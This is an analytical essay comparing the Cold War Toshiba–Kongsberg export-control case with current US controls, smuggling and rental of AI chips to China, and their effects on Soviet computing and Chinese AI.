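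This uncertainty largely explains why the damage estimates varied so widely, from $1 billion to $100 billion according to King's College London, which does not say how anyone arrived at either figure. Wrubel gives separate estimates for two tasks. Modifying American detection equipment to hear the quieter submarines might cost more than $10 billion. Regaining the US Navy's former advantage might cost $25 to $30 billion over fifteen to twenty years.

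Neither measures the cost of the sale alone unless the sale caused all of the quieting. If it caused a tenth, the $30 billion becomes $3 billion. The United States would have spent some of the money anyway, and had already put more than $1.4 billion into designing a new attack submarine, the Seawolf. Wicken mentions that the Navy was fighting for a larger budget at the time, so it had little reason to choose a low number. Japan disputed the American view of the damage.

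### The penalties, and which precedent the case supports

Japan punished Toshiba Machine before Congress did. In May 1987 it banned the company from all trade with fourteen Soviet-bloc countries for a year. King's College London values the lost trade at more than $100 million. C. Itoh lost the right to sell machine tools to those countries for three months, and Wako Koeki got a warning letter. Police arrested two senior Toshiba Machine officials. The parent company's chairman and president resigned, although its own investigation found it had not known about the sale. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,000, a far smaller penalty than the ban.

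Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and stopped the firm's business with the Warsaw Pact. Police were investigating eight people but had charged only one when Norway's two-year time limit for prosecuting export offences ran out on June 4, 1987.

Many in Congress thought all this too lenient, and some members called for a ban on everything Toshiba made. The Reagan administration disagreed. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) argued that mandatory sanctions would invite retaliation and discourage allies from helping with future investigations. By then, Japan had raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five, and both Japan and Norway were hiring more licensing staff. The administration wanted to keep the power to punish foreign firms but decide for itself when to use it.

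Congress made sanctions compulsory anyway, in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. Section 2443 of the act was narrower than the ban on Toshiba products that people often remember. For three years it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, and excluded both from US government contracts. The two parent companies also lost government contracts, with some exceptions, but could still sell to the American public. Keeping that market mattered a great deal to Toshiba, whose American sales were worth billions of dollars a year.

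This episode can be read as part of either precedent. COCOM's controls failed to stop the sale, which had nothing to do with the price of memory chips. The punishment is harder to classify, because Congress put it in a trade act when it was already angry with Japan over chips. Europeans had suspected commercial motives in COCOM before. Wicken quotes a Norwegian trade magazine complaining that American computers could be sold almost freely in the Soviet Union, while Norwegian ones had to be slowed down first.

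The Kongsberg case shows that anger about security was enough to produce the sanctions. Norway was not flooding America with cheap chips, yet Congress gave the Norwegian companies the same penalties as the Japanese ones. Norway's defence minister said he could not remember a comparable case provoking such a strong American reaction. The trade dispute with Japan probably explains why the public fury fell mainly on Toshiba, and why a congressman smashed a Toshiba radio.

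### The wider Soviet effort

The propeller machines were one purchase in a large Soviet programme to acquire Western technology. Wrubel describes two parallel operations. One, under the Military Industrial Commission, collected blueprints and single examples of Western weapons and dual-use equipment so that Soviet engineers could improve their own designs. The other, run by the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services, obtained manufacturing and testing equipment for arms factories. The Toshiba sale fits the second. The KGB's Directorate T handled scientific and technical espionage, but the Soviets also made many acquisitions legally, through published research, scientific exchanges and ordinary trade. According to a 1985 press report, they had illegally obtained 30,000 pieces of equipment and 40,000 technical documents since the late 1970s.

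Front companies and willing Western firms did much of the illegal buying, often through Sweden, Austria or Switzerland, which were outside COCOM. To stop this, COCOM members used certificates in which the importing country's government confirmed that goods had arrived and promised that nobody would re-export them without permission. The certificates could not stop Toshiba Machine, which shipped directly to the Soviet Union and lied about the product.

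Few people were checking exports. COCOM had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, and Norway had six officials overseeing export licences. Governments also sometimes ignored violations. In 1976 an American firm applied to sell metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, and investigators discovered that France had been exporting similar ones without asking COCOM. According to Wrubel, Washington tolerated such evasions until the Toshiba case because it feared that pressing the allies would break up COCOM.

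### Smuggled chips

Chinese buyers of restricted AI chips also use intermediaries, but they obtain far more than the eight machines in the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The estimate counts chips by computing power, so a newer chip may count as several H100s. The total would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% confidence range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

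The lower end is better supported, because indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in individual cases. The rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that the total depends heavily on whether investigators have missed 50% or 90% of the smuggling. An earlier estimate, described in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.

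Other evidence suggests that the true figure is substantial. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be about a million H100s, well within Epoch AI's range. Customs records also suggest substantial smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some mismatch is normal, since importing countries often record where goods were made and exporting countries where they were sent, but this gap is large.

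*Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) traces chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. It also examines the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips, which matches the value of purchases by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026). When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had located substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new American licences by November 2026.

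In another case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. Grunewald sees a pattern of little-known companies ordering and receiving far more chips than their businesses could use.

In December 2026, senators tried to find out how many chips had been diverted. Jensen Huang told them he had probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025, but he did not give a number, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

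### Eight machines and hundreds of thousands of chips

The Toshiba sale stayed secret for more than four years after the first contract, and an insider may have revealed it. The machines should have been easy to track. One company made them, one shipyard received them, they were too large to smuggle in luggage, and foreign engineers had to visit repeatedly to get them working. If governments could miss that sale, they will certainly miss many AI chips, which are harder to track. A chip may pass from a designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and most of this happens outside the United States, where American police cannot simply seize the chip.

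Toshiba Machine lied in its export paperwork about what the machine could do, whereas a chip smuggler can describe an H100 accurately and lie only about who will end up with it. An inspector who opened the box would not discover that lie.

One proposed remedy is to verify where the chips are, which the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require in some form. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five approaches, including GPS, video inspections and inventory software, and found only two secure and accurate enough: sending an inspector, and measuring how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, the signal method always found at least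 as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. The method still has serious limitations, and Feldgoise expects it to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs but not to end smuggling.

Chips are in one respect easier to control than machine tools. A milling machine can cut propellers for decades, so a single sale did lasting harm that later enforcement could not undo, even if COCOM stopped nearly all the others. AI chips fall behind within a few years and a developer needs thousands of them, so Chinese firms that depend on smuggling have to keep doing it. This gives investigators more chances to catch them. It also makes partial enforcement worthwhile, because American controls that leak quite badly can still leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have.

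### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Tracking chips does not stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad. A company can rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, train a model on them over the internet and download the result. Until November 2026 this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was based in China. COCOM faced no close equivalent, because a Soviet shipyard that rented time on a milling machine in Japan would still have had to ship the propeller home. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. If that estimate is comparable with Epoch AI's, smuggling supplies somewhat more than renting does.

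The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, is meant to close this route. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in the chip rules. That is about 760 H100s. Operators cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work among several linked data centres.

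The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's lawyers think some of the department's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal are open to challenge. Separately, because of the risk of diversion, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

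Enforcing this will require officials to know who is using a data centre and sometimes what for. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a customer sees, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. These systems run on the same chips. A company can also meet an ownership test on paper. Ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly created Singapore company three weeks after the United States extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered firms worldwide in 2023, and Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner four days later. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that American rules still allow sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

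Washington will therefore depend on governments such as Malaysia's and Singapore's, as it once depended on Japan's and Norway's. In the new rule, the Commerce Department warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they may buy. In 1987 the State Department advised keeping such threats vague and letting officials decide when to carry them out. Congress rejected that advice in the Toshiba case, but the Commerce Department has now more or less followed it.

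## The effect on the target: Soviet computing and Chinese AI

Export controls can leak badly and still slow a rival down. Measuring this effect requires estimating how far behind the rival would have been without them. Nobody has done this convincingly for the Soviet Union, although American officials produced several estimates of the US lead time, the number of years the United States was ahead in a technology.

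### Estimates of the lead

*Hard Then, Harder Now* collects the best-known judgements. Philip Hanson, in a 1981 book on Soviet trade with the West, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay Soviet progress. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

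The Office of the Secretary of Defense published larger figures in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It reported that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. Its analysts attributed most of the change to chipmaking equipment that the Soviets had bought abroad, more than 2,500 major pieces in about a decade. Lind and Mastanduno trace the finding to the Farewell documents, which came from an engineer in the KGB's Directorate T.

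To illustrate how much a change like that could matter, suppose that chip performance doubles every two years. A lead of 10 years is then five doublings, so the leader's chips are 32 times as good. A lead of 12 years makes them 64 times as good, and a lead of 4–6 years makes them 4 to 8 times as good. Real chips did not improve this regularly, but on these assumptions the Soviets would have closed most of the performance gap while remaining 4–6 years behind.

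The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The Pentagon's figures cover the whole lead, whatever caused it, and count Japan as part of the West. Mountain was writing about a lead to which controls had contributed. His two to five years is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 10–12 only a few years earlier if he meant the whole American lead, but both could be right if he meant only the part that the controls had added.

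The Soviet lag also varied by field. A 1983 intelligence estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West's, but as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when each side first delivered equivalent civilian products and found an American lead of four to six years in microprocessors, three to five in memory chips and about ten in magnetic disks.

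However, a first delivery may be a small batch. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA analysts suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. They thought that counting volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead. But they also believed that the Soviets had enough computers for their most important military projects, though not for everyone else. The date of the first good chip matters most for a missile that needs one guidance computer, while volume matters more for a factory system or a telephone network.

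None of these estimates compares the actual Soviet Union with one that could buy freely. The Pentagon's analysts had Soviet records showing that arms ministries got only about a third of the Western items they requested each year, and took this as strong evidence that controls and counterintelligence were working. It is some evidence, but requests can fail for other reasons, and the requests grew by about 15% a year. The Pentagon was also campaigning for tighter controls, so it had a motive to emphasise how much the Soviets had gained from the leaks.

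### Why the Soviets absorbed technology badly

The Soviets often had trouble with technology even when they could buy it. In the 1970s they bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, which stores data on wires coated with a magnetic film and resists radiation well enough for use in missiles. The Japanese handed over the plant in Yerevan, Armenia, in December 1976. It was supposed to produce 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity. The CIA analysts relay one explanation, that the fault lay with poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. The Japanese firm itself stopped making plated-wire memory the year it delivered the factory.

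The Soviet Union was weak at absorption, the ability to use, copy, spread and improve the foreign technology a country obtains. Soviet engineers copied American designs closely, even keeping most of the part number of Intel's 8080A processor. But their versions of American microprocessors typically appeared four to seven years after the originals, by which time the Americans had moved on to newer designs. Copying also got harder as chips got more complex, because an engineer had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then work out how to manufacture the result. The Office of the Secretary of Defense predicted that this difficulty would widen the gap again.

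Central planning gave Soviet managers little reason to improve production. A factory director who stopped production to install a new process risked missing the quota, and he had no competitors forcing him to change. Lind and Mastanduno repeat Hanson's story of Soviet plant managers who made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and the number of turns. The Soviet Union also had no large consumer market for computers. American chipmakers credited much of their progress to huge production runs, which quickly exposed faults in their processes. Soviet factories made too few chips to learn this way.

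Soviet buyers also competed with each other. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe archival records in which a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines, and agencies outbid one another. The Pentagon described a more orderly system, in which a commission drew up lists and assigned each item to a collector.

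The Soviet arms industry absorbed some Western technology well. Soviet officials estimated that documents about the American F-18 fighter saved about five years in developing a radar. Soviet managers tended to exaggerate such savings to make themselves look important, but the Pentagon found thousands of military projects that had used Western material. The civilian economy benefited much less, partly because secrecy kept military advances from spreading.

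Galeev and Sastry say that COCOM worked "for all intents and purposes", though they later call its results mixed. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet system did more damage than the embargo. The CIA analysts' explanation of the computer gap supports this view. The nine causes it lists include quotas, secrecy, weak incentives and officials' fear that computers could help dissidents, but not Western export controls.

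Still, the Pentagon's evidence suggests that denying the Soviets chipmaking equipment mattered. If 2,500 pieces of it helped them gain six years, keeping more of it from them would probably have preserved some of the West's lead. Because the Soviets could not improve what they bought, they also depended on further purchases, which the controls could block. COCOM plausibly delayed the Soviets by a few years in particular technologies, while central planning explains why they did not catch up in computing over four decades.

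### What the controls cost the United States

The standard estimate of the economic cost comes from a National Academy of Sciences panel, which found that strict controls had reduced American technology firms' sales by $9.3 billion in 1985 and employment across the economy by 188,000 jobs, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* (January 1987). Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the study.

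The panel had no obvious bias against the controls, as a former Air Force chief of staff led it and a former defence secretary was a member. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, it found that the controls had not significantly improved American security. It recommended ending the Pentagon's effective veto over technology sales and bringing American rules into line with those of the NATO allies.

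In support of the controls, the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet use of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20–50 billion a year. Subtracting the Academy's $9.3 billion in lost sales from this estimate would not give the net benefit of the controls. The Pentagon was estimating the damage from technology that the Soviets had obtained despite the controls, so its figure does not show how much more they would have obtained without them. Lost sales are also worth more than lost profits.

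American exporters make a similar complaint today. In an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, 82% of firms with delayed licences said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order (Khalid 2026, *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*). These firms want faster licences, and the survey covers many products besides AI chips. The best AI chips have no equally good Chinese substitute, so a refused licence hurts the buyer more.

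### China's chips

The weakest part of China's chip industry is lithography. The Dutch and American controls stop Chinese chipmakers from buying ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints fine patterns in several passes, which adds cost and errors. By 2025 SMIC had used these machines to make 5-nanometre chips and Huawei's 7-nanometre Ascend 910B AI chip (smaller numbers mean newer generations). TSMC was then making 3-nanometre chips, and a much larger share of them worked than of SMIC's.

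China has since made progress on tools. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Khalid, 2026) cites an assessment that Chinese toolmakers have reached a level that seemed implausible a few years ago. It adds that Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen to make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale, possibly in 2026. But in October, *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) judged that China's own advanced deep ultraviolet machines were not ready for production, although chipmakers might receive one by the end of the year. China relies on 343 machines of this type for advanced chips, and Chiu argues that foreign firms are speeding China's progress by continuing to service equipment there.

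Huawei's sales are a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make because, according to Galeev and Sastry, TSMC may have made millions of high-end AI chips for Huawei despite the controls. Rhodium Group projects that the American advantage in computing power in 2027 will be twelvefold if the controls are strictly enforced and sixfold if they are not. The difference suggests how much Chinese firms still rely on smuggled, rented and licensed American chips.

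### China's models

China has come closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Lind and Mastanduno write that experts thought R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, rivalled models from OpenAI. Two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and ByteDance, said that their new models beat OpenAI's on some tests. These comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so they may understate the American lead.

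The two-year doubling rule would convert a sixfold gap in computing power into about five years, but it doesn't apply here because companies buy more chips as well as better ones, so total computing power grows much faster than the performance of a single chip. A Chinese company also does not need to match all of America's computing power to train one good model. It can put a large share of its chips into one training run and use more efficient methods. DeepSeek used such methods to train R1 on fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals used. Those were still Nvidia chips, so R1 is better evidence that Chinese engineers are skilled than that China can supply its own chips.

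Chatham House (2026) argues that controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI because AI has outgrown a hardware-based approach. This seems too strong. Chips still limit how many experiments a company can run, how many customers it can serve and how many AI agents it can deploy. Two countries could have equally good models while one ran ten times as many copies.

Even a small American lead in models could matter a great deal. Rhodium's analysts describe a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has limited time to use its advantage in computing power before AI systems can build their successors unaided. If they are right, the side that is ahead at that point might pull away quickly. Jensen Huang and others expect recursive self-improvement to be another step in ordinary progress, in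 which case a lead of a few months is a small commercial advantage.

### Do controls speed up self-reliance?

Washington had already tried to hold back Chinese computing in the early 2000s, when it restricted sales of high-performance processors to China. Commerce Department officials talked of keeping the country "two generations behind". In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, James Lewis, who helped to negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, writes that sales were hard to restrict because manufacturers made chips by the billion, and that buyers could substitute older chips for new ones. In his view, the attempt encouraged China to work harder on its own chip industry.

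Lewis applies the same reasoning to the current controls, but only to chips. He thinks restrictions on chipmaking tools have set China back by years, whereas those on chips have mainly increased Chinese subsidies and espionage. He would therefore sell China chips but withhold the tools. Lind and Mastanduno go further and suggest that scarcity may be making Chinese firms more inventive, for example by forcing them to write more efficient software.

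The controls probably did not create China's drive for self-reliance. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) points out that self-reliance was Communist Party doctrine before the United States restricted chips. The history that Lewis recounts also shows the limits of that drive, because China still could not make the best chips two decades after it resolved to try harder. Chinese engineers' efficient methods also work on American chips, so American companies can adopt those that China publishes.

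The controls probably changed what Chinese companies wanted, though Lewis notes that they would still rather buy American chips, which are better. That preference supports Huang's argument that sales would keep them dependent. But Beijing is holding back the H200, so Washington can no longer restore that dependence just by allowing sales. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that selling chips would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

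Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining narrow restrictions with steady investment in American innovation. The evidence on chips fits this conclusion. China still lacks the best lithography machines, and a lack of money or effort does not easily explain the delay. The success of Chinese models is weaker evidence either way, because nobody knows whether Chinese companies would have been level or ahead if they could have bought every chip they wanted.

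### A target more like Japan

China looks much more like 1980s Japan than the Soviet Union in its ability to absorb technology. Japanese chipmakers took up an American technology, improved the manufacturing and beat American firms in the memory market. Chinese firms have done something similar in other industries and now supply about 80% of the world's solar cell exports and 80% of its lithium-ion batteries. Soviet computers, by contrast, rarely sold even in other Eastern Bloc countries.

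China can also hire people who know how the technology works. Huawei has recruited many former employees of ASML and American toolmakers for a research centre that will develop lithography machines. The Soviet Union had a few such recruits, including the American engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, but Galeev and Sastry treat them as rare exceptions.

Some Soviet problems have reappeared in China in a milder form. Chinese companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips and used them inefficiently, and Beijing is trying to get provinces to coordinate rather than protect their own firms. But a Chinese company that wastes its chips can lose customers to a rival, a risk that Soviet ministries did not face.

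Japan could buy American chipmaking equipment throughout its rise, which greatly limits the comparison with China. Its success shows what a capable country can do with the best tools, but not how quickly a country can replace them. In lithography, China has to catch up with machines that ASML keeps improving. Soviet engineers failed at the same problem, but China's companies and engineers are much more like Japan's.
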